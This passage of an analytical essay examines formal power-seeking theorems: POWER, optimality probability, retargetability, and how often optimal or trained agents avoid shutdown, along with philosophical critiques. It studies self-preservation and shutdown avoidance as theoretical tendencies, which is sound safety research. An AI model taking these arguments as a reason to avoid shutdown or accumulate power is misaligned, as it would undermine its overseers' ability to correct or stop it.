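POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state, but not whether an optimal agent would go there. For that, Turner and colleagues use optimality probability, the probability that an action is optimal for a reward function drawn from D. They say one action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER as the state the other leads to. If chance affects the next state, they compare expected POWER.

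The table shows both quantities for the three actions at Start, under independent uniform rewards.

| Action at Start | POWER of next state, γ → 1 | Optimality probability, γ → 0 | Optimality probability, γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Stop | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.235 |
| Go to Left | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.294 |
| Go to Right | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.471 |

An agent with γ near 0 chooses the next state with the highest reward, so it is equally likely to choose each action. As γ approaches 1, the options each action leaves open start to matter, and the two measures rank the actions in the same order.

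A theorem about actions explains this agreement. Suppose the futures after one action contain a copy of the futures after another. If the agent can't return to the original state after taking the second action, then the first gives it at least as much POWER for most distributions. If the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking that action or an equivalent one, then the first is also optimal at least as often for most distributions. Without such conditions, the agent might take the second action, come back and then take the first, so the two sets of futures would not be separate alternatives.

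The six-state environment meets these conditions because the agent never returns to Start and each action leads to a separate part of the environment. Going right is therefore optimal at least as often as going left, and going left at least as often as stopping, for most distributions and at every γ. In the table, going right is optimal for 47% of goals, which is more than either alternative but not a majority.

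Turner and colleagues also mention a robot in a room with a vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer do anything that requires an intact one, so they suggest that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. This is weaker than a tendency to protect the vase, because the robot may still break it later if its goal gives more reward for a broken vase in the long run. If the vase's condition doesn't affect the reward, breaking it and leaving it intact can both be optimal.

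### Long-run behaviour and shutdown

Most environments are too irregular for one set of futures to copy another at every time step. Turner and colleagues relax this requirement by looking at agents that maximise their average reward per step over an infinite future. Rewards received for only a limited time don't affect this average, which depends on the fraction of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. They call these fractions a recurrent state distribution.

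From Start, an agent can settle in Stop, Left, Right or Twin, or spend half its time in Left and half in Partner. Alternating between Right and Twin is dominated here too. These long-run patterns determine POWER at γ = 1. If the patterns available from s contain a copy of the undominated patterns available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ at γ = 1 for most distributions. Delays no longer matter, so the state that offers three end states after a forced step now has more POWER than the one that offers two immediately.

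A companion theorem concerns where agents end up. It compares two sets of long-run patterns, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and the remaining undominated patterns share no states with either set. For most distributions, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller to contain a pattern with the highest average reward. So if an agent can settle in any of two or more states, then for most distributions, settling somewhere other than a given one of those states is at least as likely to be optimal as settling there. If there are three such states, it is false that, for most distributions, settling in the given state is at least as likely to be optimal as settling elsewhere.

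The same reasoning applies to shutdown. An agent that has shut down stays in a terminal state, which is only one of the places it could settle, so most distributions favour ending up elsewhere. An agent can pass through other states without settling in them, as a robot may cross the centre of a room. But it can't leave a terminal state, so an agent that will end up elsewhere must avoid shutdown completely.

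In the six-state environment, this amounts to a 76.5% chance that some other pattern is better than settling in Stop. The chance for Twin is the same, because an agent with γ close to 1 settles there for 23.5% of goals. The result is therefore not specific to shutdown, since for any single place to settle, some alternative will usually be better. Shutdown is special because entering it eliminates all of these alternatives.

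Turner and colleagues' larger example is Pac-Man, which they analyze using the game's rules but not its usual score. If a ghost is immediately to the player's left, going left leads to a "game over" screen that never changes, while going another way leaves thousands of long-run patterns of play available. Most reward functions therefore make avoiding the ghost optimal, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

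This argument holds only if the player can reach particular final states with certainty. If the ghosts moved at random and the final screen showed their positions, the player might not be able to guarantee any particular screen. The theorem would then not apply in this form, although staying alive would still leave more options. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their conditions hard to satisfy.

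*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also suggests, without proving it, that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Its proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely, and the paper cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

Having more options can hardly hurt an agent that always chooses the best one, but getting to the state with more options can take time. The claim in the title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is therefore not a tautology. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can go north or north-east. With independent uniform rewards and γ at 1, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3, and going north-east with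 probability 2/3.

The following layout produces the same four numbers:

- Going north leads to A, where the agent can stay or move on to B.
- Going north-east leads directly to B.
- From B, the agent can stay or move on to C, where it must remain.

An agent in A can settle in any of the three states, so its POWER at γ = 1 is the expected maximum of three draws, or 3/4. An agent in B can settle in only two, so its POWER is 2/3. But going north is optimal only if A has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. If B or C has the highest reward, going through A delays the agent's arrival by one step.

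At γ = 1, this delay doesn't affect POWER, because one step makes no difference to an infinite average. It does affect optimality probability, because Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at γ = 1 as the limit of those for γ just below 1, where even a small loss decides between two otherwise equal routes. Optimality probability also measures only how often an action is best, while POWER depends on how much an extra option improves the result. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a median and a mean.

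The mismatch also appears when distributions are compared by orbit. North leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions, since every long-run pattern available from B is also available from A. But north is not optimal at least as often for most distributions. That would have to hold for independent uniform rewards, whose orbit has only one member, and there north is optimal with probability 1/3 and the alternative with probability 2/3. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the example and concludes that power-seeking is not necessarily "convergently instrumental", meaning useful for a wide range of final goals.

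The same thing happens on a one-way street with four parking spaces, where there is only one route. At each space, a driver can stay or move on, except at the last, which is terminal. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, staying in the first space keeps POWER at about 4/5, while moving on reduces it to about 3/4. But for three goals out of four, the best space is a later one, so moving on is usually optimal. The driver ends up in the terminal space for only a quarter of goals. Optimal drivers can therefore tend to move towards a terminal state even though they tend not to end up in it.

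The two measures agree when actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set then tends both to give the agent more POWER and to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think this condition is fairly common where actions are irreversible. Shutdown is a clear example, because an agent that has shut down can't reach any of the alternatives. In the layout above, the condition fails because both routes lead to B and C.

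### Whether every permutation deserves equal weight

Designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards at random. A company that builds a cleaning robot might reward clean floors, but it would be unlikely to consider a goal that assigns the same rewards arbitrarily among all possible arrangements of the house. Many shuffled goals might even be impossible to express with the features designers use, such as the amount of dirt on the floor.

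Turner and colleagues concede that some members of an orbit are more likely to be specified in practice than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they say it may still be hard to find a member that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This may be true, but it is a claim about engineering difficulty, which counting permutations can't establish. The result also depends on how the goals are weighted. In the orbit of single-state goals, Right leads Stop by two to one. If designers were more than twice as likely to reward Stop as Right, and equally likely to reward Right and Twin, Stop would lead instead.

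Power-seeking goals need not be much more complicated than others. A short program can turn a goal that favours stopping into one that favours going right by swapping the relevant states before it looks up the reward. If this takes k extra bits, and each extra bit halves a goal's prior weight, then the goals that favour going right have at least 2^(−k) times the total weight of those that favour stopping. But this bound is very weak. At k = 15, it is about 0.003%, and k may grow with the environment, because the program must specify which states to swap. The argument also does not show that designers are likely to choose power-seeking goals.

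We could instead define "most" by putting a broad prior over all possible distributions D and checking whether Right has more POWER than Stop with probability above one half. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "most", and the probability is well defined once we have a prior. Choosing the prior is harder, because the possible distributions over reward functions form an infinite-dimensional space, which has no natural uniform distribution.

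One option is to draw a single reward function uniformly at random and let D give it probability 1. In that case, Right has more POWER than Stop with probability 2/3, the same proportion as 480 out of 720. Another option is to draw D from a Dirichlet process, a standard method for generating random distributions around a central one. But someone has to choose that centre, and the obvious choice is uniform rewards, which brings back the assumption that the broad prior was meant to replace.

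A prior that treats all states alike must give the same weight to every member of an orbit. By the orbit theorems, Right is then at least as likely to have more POWER than Stop as Stop is to have more than Right. Right's advantage comes from its extra place to settle, not from the equal weights, but those weights do require us to treat Stop like any other state before we know the goal. That is reasonable for an observer who knows only the map of the environment, but much less so for designers who want to be able to switch their system off and may reward it for complying.

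Treating states alike also depends on having a list of states. If the modeller splits Stop into ten versions that the agent can choose between, ten single-state goals favour stopping and only two favour going right. Comparing states across an orbit avoids choosing one particular D, but the comparison still depends on which differences the modeller records as separate states.

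## Retargetability: from optimal agents to decision procedures

The theorems about "most" goals assume that the agent finds the best policy for whatever goal it has, which few real systems do. In 2021, Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) attempt this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* by dropping the assumption of optimality.

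"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" keeps the formula for POWER and generalises the tendency to choose from the larger of two sets of outcomes. Its argument applies to any procedure with a parameter, such as a reward function, that affects how likely each outcome is. If rearranging the parameter can redirect the procedure from the smaller set to the larger one, the procedure will favour the larger set under most settings of the parameter.

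### Three endings in Pac-Man

Their introductory example reduces the video game Pac-Man to three endings. Either a nearby ghost kills the player, or the player escapes and finishes by eating a cherry or an apple. An agent can assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in six ways.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Ending with the highest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
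| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

An agent that maximises utility dies in two of the six rows and survives in the other four, which is the familiar orbit argument. We can also test very different agents on the same six rows and count the rows in which each is more likely to die than to survive.

| How the agent chooses | Death likelier | Survival likelier | Equally likely |
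|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random among endings worth at least 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| At random among all three endings | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always death | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that picks the lowest utility dies only in the rows where death has a utility of 0. The random chooser ignores the utilities and survives with probability 2/3 in every row, because it survives in two of the three endings. Only the last agent, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", favours death more often than survival.

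The parameter doesn't have to describe a goal. Another of Turner and Tadepalli's agents takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as its parameter and dies only if the number is 1, so it survives under five of the six settings.

### Definition and counting proof

Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure "simply retargetable" from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

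For the maximiser, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry is such a permutation. It turns both rows in which the agent dies into rows in which it eats the cherry. No permutation can turn all four rows in which the agent survives into rows in which it dies, because the agent dies in only two rows and a permutation never turns two different rows into the same one.

Simple retargetability guarantees only that at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A. For a stronger result, a procedure must be n-fold retargetable, which requires n permutations that meet three conditions:

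- Whenever a parameter makes A likelier than B, each of the n permutations reverses this.
- The rearranged parameters still belong to the set of parameters under consideration.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

The proof counts the parameters in an orbit that favour each option. Suppose m of them favour A. Each of these yields n parameters that favour B, and none appears twice, so at least m × n parameters in the orbit favour B. If there are no ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit favours B. In Pac-Man, death's utility can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's, so n is 2. The two rows in which the maximiser dies yield exactly the four rows in which it survives.

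The ratio of two to one depends on considering all six rows, and restricting the parameters can change the result. If a designer would never give the apple a utility of 10, only four rows remain, and the maximiser dies in two of them. If she considers only rows in which death has the highest utility, the maximiser always dies and is no longer retargetable.

Having more outcomes in B is not always enough either. Suppose a player who escapes the ghost can't guarantee either fruit, but can choose which one is 70% likely and which is 30% likely. Surviving still offers two options and dying only one. But if the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, death is best when its utility is 10 or 9, since even in the second case the best gamble is worth only 7. The maximiser now dies in four rows out of six. For decisions between gambles, Turner and Tadepalli therefore look for copies of A within B, much as the 2021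 theorems rely on copies among visit distributions.

The formal definition is also looser than the word "retargetable" suggests. The random chooser ignores its parameter, so nothing can redirect it. It still counts as retargetable from death to survival, because the definition places a condition only on parameters that favour death, and the random chooser has none. An agent that always ate the cherry would count for the same reason. The stubborn chooser does not count, because it favours death in every row and no rearrangement changes that.

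### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is difficult for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli work out theoretically what various algorithms would learn in the game, without training any of them.

The first example is the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or a jump. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, then in each orbit it chooses one of the other actions under at least four times as many reward functions as it chooses down. The same ratio holds for a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and then settles on the one that seems best.

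But suppose that going down the ladder is the only way to survive. Most reward functions over actions still favour some other action, so the agent usually dies, whereas most reward functions over final outcomes favour going down and staying alive. Whether the agent tends to survive therefore depends on whether its parameter describes rewards for actions or for outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over immediate actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

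They next consider whether the agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. The parameter is now a reward for whatever is on the screen at step 1,000. Many more screens are possible if the agent leaves, because it can then visit other rooms and carry other combinations of items. If 50 times as many screens were possible after leaving as after staying, an agent that always reached the screen with the highest reward would stay in the first room for at most one in 51 reward functions, ignoring ties. This calculation counts each distinct screen as a separate possible goal, so it depends on the encoding, as the earlier Pac-Man results do.

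For learning algorithms, Turner and Tadepalli use a more realistic kind of reward. Each of the four types of item has a fixed weight, and the agent's reward is the total weight of the items it holds at the end. An orbit then contains at most 24 arrangements of the weights, instead of an enormous number of arrangements of screens.

The deep Q-network (DQN) is an influential 2015 algorithm for learning Atari games. According to Turner and Tadepalli, it does not explore well enough to leave the first room, so a reward for a sword in another room has no effect on what it learns. DQN resembles the stubborn chooser because every arrangement of the weights produces a policy that stays in the first room.

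Now suppose an algorithm can also explore the three rooms to the right, one of which contains a sword. The weights are all positive and distinct. If the trained policy stays in the first room and takes the key, Turner and Tadepalli infer that the key has a higher weight than the sword, since otherwise the agent would have fetched the sword. Swapping the two weights therefore makes the agent leave the first room.

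This result is much weaker than the one for screens. A single exchange establishes only simple retargetability, which means at least as many arrangements lead the agent out of the room as keep it there. Turner and Tadepalli also list "sword and key" among the combinations the agent can finish with. With positive weights, both items together are worth more than either alone, so an ideal agent would always leave. The exchange therefore matters only for an algorithm that sometimes stops with only the key.

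Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that returns to promising places and explores from there, is probably even more retargetable, because it can discover more of the level. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are generally easier to redirect from one outcome to another, because a good learning algorithm can learn whichever task its designers reward.

They illustrate this with a reward of 1 for the initial state and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If the designers move the reward to the end of the game, only an algorithm that explores very well will learn to get there. The example also shows that retargetability can help designers, because the algorithm that can learn to finish the game can also learn to stay at the start if they reward that.

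In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli thought that training an agent was not yet dangerous, because reinforcement learning could not produce agents that could keep themselves active against their designers' wishes. They attributed this to a lack of ability rather than incentive, and predicted that sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. They are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they note that the results do not prove that anyone will build such agents, and give no cause for concern if the system shares human interests or if its decision-making is not retargetable.

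### Training process, policy and state

The paper treats retargetability as a property of the training process, power-seeking as a property of the trained policy, and average optimal value as a property of the states that the policy reaches.

Training takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a policy. Training usually involves chance, so the same parameter can produce different policies with different probabilities. Each policy, together with the environment and a starting state, determines how likely different sequences of events are. Retargetability concerns how these probabilities change when someone rearranges the parameter and trains again. A policy seeks power if its actions lead to states with high average optimal value.

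The retargetability theorem covers only the step from parameters to sets of outcomes in this chain. To conclude that trained policies seek power, we must also assume that reaching the larger set requires passing through states with high average optimal value. Turner and Tadepalli present this as generally true because such states usually lead to many others, but it does not always hold. In the earlier example of going north or north-east, most goals favoured the route to the state with less POWER.

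Power-seeking in this sense also implies nothing about motives. The random chooser in Pac-Man has no goal, but two times out of three it escapes the ghost and reaches a state with more options. A policy trained specifically to gather resources could reach the same kind of state. Both count as seeking power under this definition, although we would expect them to behave very differently if someone tried to stop them.

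### From most settings to one system

The earlier objection that designers don't pick goals at random also applies to retargetability. The theorem compares the systems a company would get from many different settings, but it doesn't describe the system the company actually has.

Suppose a machine can stop after any of 1,000 steps, and each of 1,000 goals rewards stopping after a different step. After the first step, continuing is optimal for 999 of the goals. A designer who wants the machine to stop there can choose the remaining goal. The ratio of 999 to one would matter if she chose a goal at random, or if training often produced a different goal from the one she rewarded.

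The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related point about the word "most" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). An agent chooses what is best given its beliefs, including any uncertainty about its goal. What it would have chosen under a rearranged goal doesn't affect its choice. So "most" has to refer to how easily the designers or the environment could have produced a different goal, and Thorstad thinks this requires a separate argument.

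He gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the four acts have different moral values, there are 24 ways to assign those values to the acts, and helping is best in six. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, an agent that picks the act with the highest value is three-fold retargetable from helping the lady to harming her. But this gives us no reason to expect a person with ordinary morals to harm her.

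The example works because we already know a lot about people with ordinary morals. Defenders of the theorem can reply that designers know much less about what a new system has learned, and that the number of ways to go wrong matters more when designers have less control. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals represented inside it, and that different rewards would instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most reward functions would produce agents that seek power.

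Thorstad objects that this speculation goes well beyond the formal results and needs a detailed argument. Even if it is true, we still would not know which reward functions designers would use. The number of alternatives matters when a reward that looks sensible to its designers gives the system a goal they did not intend. But how often that happens depends on training, and we cannot determine it by rearranging rewards.

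#### Dreamland

Thorstad also challenges the counting argument by applying it to a case where all the agent can do is count sheep. In the six-state environment, he replaces Stop with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. There, it can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can only count sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains copies of all the futures available from Left and Right, so by the 2021 theorems, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as either alternative for most distributions.

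Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the states of Dreamland as essentially the same, the number of states no longer predicts what it will do. That would also undermine the original argument about shutdown, since shutdown is at a disadvantage only because it is a single state. If the agent would instead enter Dreamland, its designers can make it harmless simply by offering it a large enough Dreamland in place of an off switch.

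This is another version of splitting Stop into ten states, and Turner's reply applies here too. Whether Dreamland attracts the agent depends on which states the agent's goals can distinguish. An agent whose goals concern only the outside world gains nothing from a choice between sheep. This answers the paradox, but it means we need to know something about an agent's goals before we can predict anything from the number of options.

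#### Keeping options open and taking over

Thorstad also argues that a tendency to keep options open falls well short of a tendency to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. So an argument that an agent would disempower humanity must show both that power would help the agent and that the agent wants power more than whatever it would have to give up for it.

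In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) repeats this argument and expects many of his criticisms of the 2021 theorems to apply to the results that extend them. His criticism about designers does apply, because retargetability also compares a parameter with its rearrangements. His complaint that simple reinforcement learning is a poor model of an agent clever enough to overpower humanity applies less well. The retargetability theorem doesn't require any particular kind of reasoning, and it even covers agents that choose at random.

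Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand their instructions as badly as some warnings suggest. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused because of the harm this would cause. This suggests that a system can recognise a bad interpretation of its goal. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act, and Thorstad distinguishes between understanding moral reasons and being motivated by them.

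### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to bring the argument closer to a particular trained system. They consider only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, rather than every possible goal. They call this set the "training-compatible goal set".

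An agent can receive correct feedback throughout training and still learn an unintended goal. In the game CoinRun, an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the feedback equally well. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that a trained agent arrives in a new state, where it can either shut down or carry on. Their argument has three steps:

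1. A goal can assign any rewards to states that the agent never visited in training and still fit its training equally well. Rearranging those rewards therefore never takes a goal out of the set.
2. Take a goal for which shutting down is optimal. Exchange the reward of the shutdown state with that of another unvisited state, one that the agent can be sure of reaching and returning to repeatedly. If γ is high enough, carrying on becomes optimal.
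3. If there are n such states, there are n exchanges, and they all produce different goals. The agent is therefore n-fold retargetable, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on.

With nine suitable states, this is at least 90% of the goals. A state is suitable if the agent's expected discounted visits to it total more than one. For example, a state that the agent can reach in ten steps and then stay in is suitable if γ is above about 0.82. As γ rises, more distant states become suitable and the guaranteed share increases.

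This is an advance on the 2022 result because the argument still applies to whatever training left undetermined, however carefully the designers chose the training reward.

But Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutting down only once, while the agent can collect other rewards repeatedly. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is one state that the agent can enter immediately and stay in. The theorem then guarantees that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the goals. With independent uniform rewards and γ at 0.99, however, staying in the other state is worth 100 times its reward, so shutdown is optimal for only 0.5% of goals. Under Turner's convention, in which a terminal state gives its reward at every later step, shutdown would be optimal for half of them.

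Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training, and that it never visited the shutdown state. If the designers had trained the agent to accept shutdown, that training would have influenced the reward its goal assigns to the shutdown state, and Krakovna and Kramar could no longer rearrange that reward freely in their argument.

Their most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. They list it among the simplifications they would like later work to relax. A system that has learned to value coins will probably value them in new levels too. It won't give every unfamiliar state a separate, arbitrary reward. Even the mistake in CoinRun followed a simple rule that an observer might have guessed, which was to run to the end of the level. If training favours simple rules, most rearranged goals may be so unlikely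 that their number hardly matters. The simple rules could still favour avoiding shutdown, but we would have to examine them to find out.

### If goals really were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals for the sake of argument and imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He calls an act "convergent" if the agent is more likely to choose it than it would be by picking blindly among the options. Going right in the six-state environment would meet this low bar, because it is optimal for 47% of goals, while a blind pick among the three actions would select it a third of the time.

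Even so, he finds only three biases. The agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and make choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, although any of these may also keep the agent's options open in a particular decision. For example, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by gathering resources first.

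The bias towards later choices agrees with the power-seeking theorems, but Gallow denies that having more options is the same as having power in the ordinary sense. Choosing among more options takes more effort, and other people may resent someone who has far more choices than they do. Becoming a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try, because he values his time more and might fail. Optimal value takes account of these drawbacks if the modeller includes them in the environment, whereas a count of the available outcomes does not.

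Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals, but his results also show how much can depend on the kind of goal. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two options:

- It can rule out one outcome of its choice, which leaves the other two equally likely.
- It can pick one outcome and give it a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others.

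If the agent dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other two, it should rule out the first. This guarantees an acceptable outcome, while picking one of the other two would give it an acceptable outcome with probability 4/5. If the agent wants only one outcome, it should pick that one, because this gives it a 3/5 chance of getting it, compared with 1/2 if it rules out another. Rearranging the outcomes changes neither result, so all members of an orbit favour the same kind of choice, and a maximiser is not retargetable in either direction.

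Such conflicts matter less when an agent could gain almost complete control. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would do well under almost any goal, so Tarsney expects most agents with a good chance of such control to find it tempting, unless seeking it has serious downsides or they already expect to do well without it. He thinks the usefulness of power may be relatively little help in predicting what agents will do when power is widely spread and pursuing it is risky and rules out other things they might want. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly so, but he adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

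## Whether POWER belongs to a position or to a system

Turner and his co-authors attribute power sometimes to a state and sometimes to an agent. They write that one state "affords the agent" more power than another, which makes power something a state provides. But they also define power as an ability, and give the example of a physically restrained person, who has little of it. *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, a summary by a reader who checked the details with Turner, refers to "the power of a state". *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes the same theory as a way of "quantifying agent power", and in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner called power "one's ability to achieve a range of different things".

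The choice of words matters mainly when we compare agents. Suppose a company replaces a clumsy robot with a clever one that has the same body and stands in the same room. Most people would say the new robot can achieve more, but its POWER is the same as the old one's.

### The argument for position

The argument that POWER describes a position and not the system that occupies it has three premises and a conclusion:

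1. A measure can tell us only about things that its value varies with.
2. POWER varies with the state, the actions available, the transition probabilities, the discount rate γ and the reward distribution D.
3. POWER does not vary with the policy that the system actually follows.
4. So for a given γ and D, two systems with the same actions in the same state have the same POWER, however different their skill or their aims.

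The first premise, that POWER varies with the state, doesn't prove that POWER belongs to the state. A body's weight varies with the planet it is on, and we still call it the body's weight. But the argument doesn't depend on that premise. POWER can't measure a system's skill because it stays the same when the skill changes.

POWER also depends on γ and D, which are not part of a position in any ordinary sense. γ reflects how much the agent cares about later rewards, so one aspect of its aims does affect the result. Its other aims can enter through D, since an observer who knows what the agent wants can put all of D's weight on that goal. The agent's skill cannot enter through either γ or D. The conclusion holds because it compares systems under the same γ and D, but a position has POWER only relative to some collection of goals and some degree of patience.

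#### What a position includes

The second premise counts a great deal as part of the position. Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors and sensors as part of its environment, and the transition probabilities describe what happens when those motors run. Suppose a locked door blocks the way from Right to Twin, and rewards are independent and uniform. A system with the key can cross, so its POWER in Right is 2/3. A system without the key can only stay where it is, so its POWER is 1/2. Since both systems are in the same room, the model needs either two states, "Right with key" and "Right without key", or two separate environments to represent the difference.

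The same applies to a strong arm, money in the bank or an account with permission to change a database. A position in this sense includes everything about a system that affects the results of its actions, not just its location.

POWER does not include everything that would help an agent. Giving a lost walker a map doesn't change the walker's POWER, because the best route out of the forest was already available and optimal value assumes that the agent knows it. A chess program that suggests good moves would likewise add nothing to a player's POWER. A key does raise POWER, because it opens routes that were not available before.

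Whether knowledge counts as part of a person's position depends on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose a safe has a million possible combinations. If each action is entering one combination, then anyone standing in front of the safe can open it, because one of those actions works. If the modeller lists "open the safe" as a single action, only people who know the combination can take it, so their knowledge becomes part of their position. Knowledge stays out of the position only if the modeller describes actions at a low level, such as hand movements or motor commands.

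#### A planner and a fixed program

The third premise follows from the formula for POWER, which for each goal uses the best policy that the environment allows. Two robots with the same body in Right would both have a POWER of 2/3, even if one plans the best route for any goal it receives and the other runs a program that always makes it stay. If people gave the robots goals at random, the planner would average a reward of 2/3 per step and the other robot only 1/2.

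In the AXRP interview, Turner accepted a similar result for chess. If two bad players face each other, both have the power to win, since each could beat the other by playing optimally.

If we removed every action that a system is not going to take, each deterministic system would have only one possible future and a POWER of 1/2. This seems right for the fixed program, which will never give the command to cross to Twin, so crossing is arguably not available to it. But the same reasoning applies to the planner. At any moment it has a particular goal, and if that goal favours Twin, it will never choose to stay.

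To say what a system could do, we therefore have to hold some things constant and vary others. POWER holds the body constant and varies the program. We could instead hold the program constant and vary the goal, which would give the planner 2/3 and the fixed program 1/2. Only the second method distinguishes the two robots.

With these qualifications, the argument that POWER belongs to a position succeeds. We can still say that a system "has" the POWER of its state, in the sense that someone at the theatre has a good view because of where they are sitting, whether or not they watch the play.

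### Policies that nobody would find

Turner and colleagues recognise that this leads to strange results. For example, there is a policy under which a reader of their paper picks a winning lottery ticket, but they think it would be wrong to say the reader has the power to win with high probability.

The example is clearest for scratch cards, where the printer has already determined which cards win. Suppose a shop has 1,000 cards, only one of which wins, and a customer can take one card. One policy takes the winning card, so the optimal value for the goal of winning is as high as if the prize were certain. But a customer who can't see under the coating wins one time in a thousand. This problem doesn't arise if the draw takes place after the sale and the model treats it as chance, because then no ticket is a better choice than any other.

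A model could also treat the customer's ignorance as a limit on what anyone in that position can observe, since no customer, however clever, can see through the coating. This would require a different kind of model, because the agent in a Markov decision process always knows its state. But the lottery result would then be a problem with how the position was described, not with the idea of measuring positions.

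Other kinds of ignorance can't be handled this way. A chess player who misses a winning move can see the whole board, and a better player would have found the move from the same information, so the shortfall comes from the player.

Turner, who posts on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, gave a more extreme example in a short talk in June 2020. A person is facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Turner argued that human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone who saw it. If so, the optimal policy for almost any goal would begin with those twitches, and the person has high average optimal value, and therefore a lot of POWER, despite being about to die. Whether such twitches exist is speculation, and one commenter found the idea plausible but wasn't sure it was probable.

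*Three Notions of "Power"* discusses a less exotic case, that of Jesty, who immunised people against smallpox using cowpox, a disease of cattle. It argues that the hard part was figuring out what to do, and that he couldn't leave this to others because there were too many charlatans and naysayers. Many other farmers also had infected cows. They lacked his idea, but they could have done what he did, so they had as much POWER as he had as far as smallpox was concerned.

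### Suboptimal POWER

Turner's solution in the 2020 talk was to ask how well a particular algorithm could achieve many different goals from a given situation. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* turns this into a definition. It represents the agent by a function called pol. Given a goal and a value of γ, pol returns the policy that the agent would come up with, which is roughly the best one it knows. Suboptimal POWER is then

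POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of V_pol(s′), for R drawn from D.

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches after following its policy for one step from s, and V_pol(s′) is the discounted sum of reward it collects from there under the same policy. The sum starts at s′, so it leaves out the reward of s, as ordinary POWER does. If pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, the two measures are equal.

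#### Five outcomes

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with an environment that has a starting state, five possible outcomes and 10^(10^10) actions.

- From the start, half of the actions lead to a left branch and half to a right branch.
- From the left branch, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2.
- From the right branch, one action leads to outcome 3, one leads to outcome 4, and all the others lead to outcome 5.

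The agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches. It can try out actions in a simulator but has no other information, so at first it acts at random. It soon learns how to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5. It will almost certainly never discover the two actions that lead to outcomes 3 and 4.

Turner and colleagues describe three stages of knowledge. With independent uniform rewards and γ at 1, the scores are as follows.

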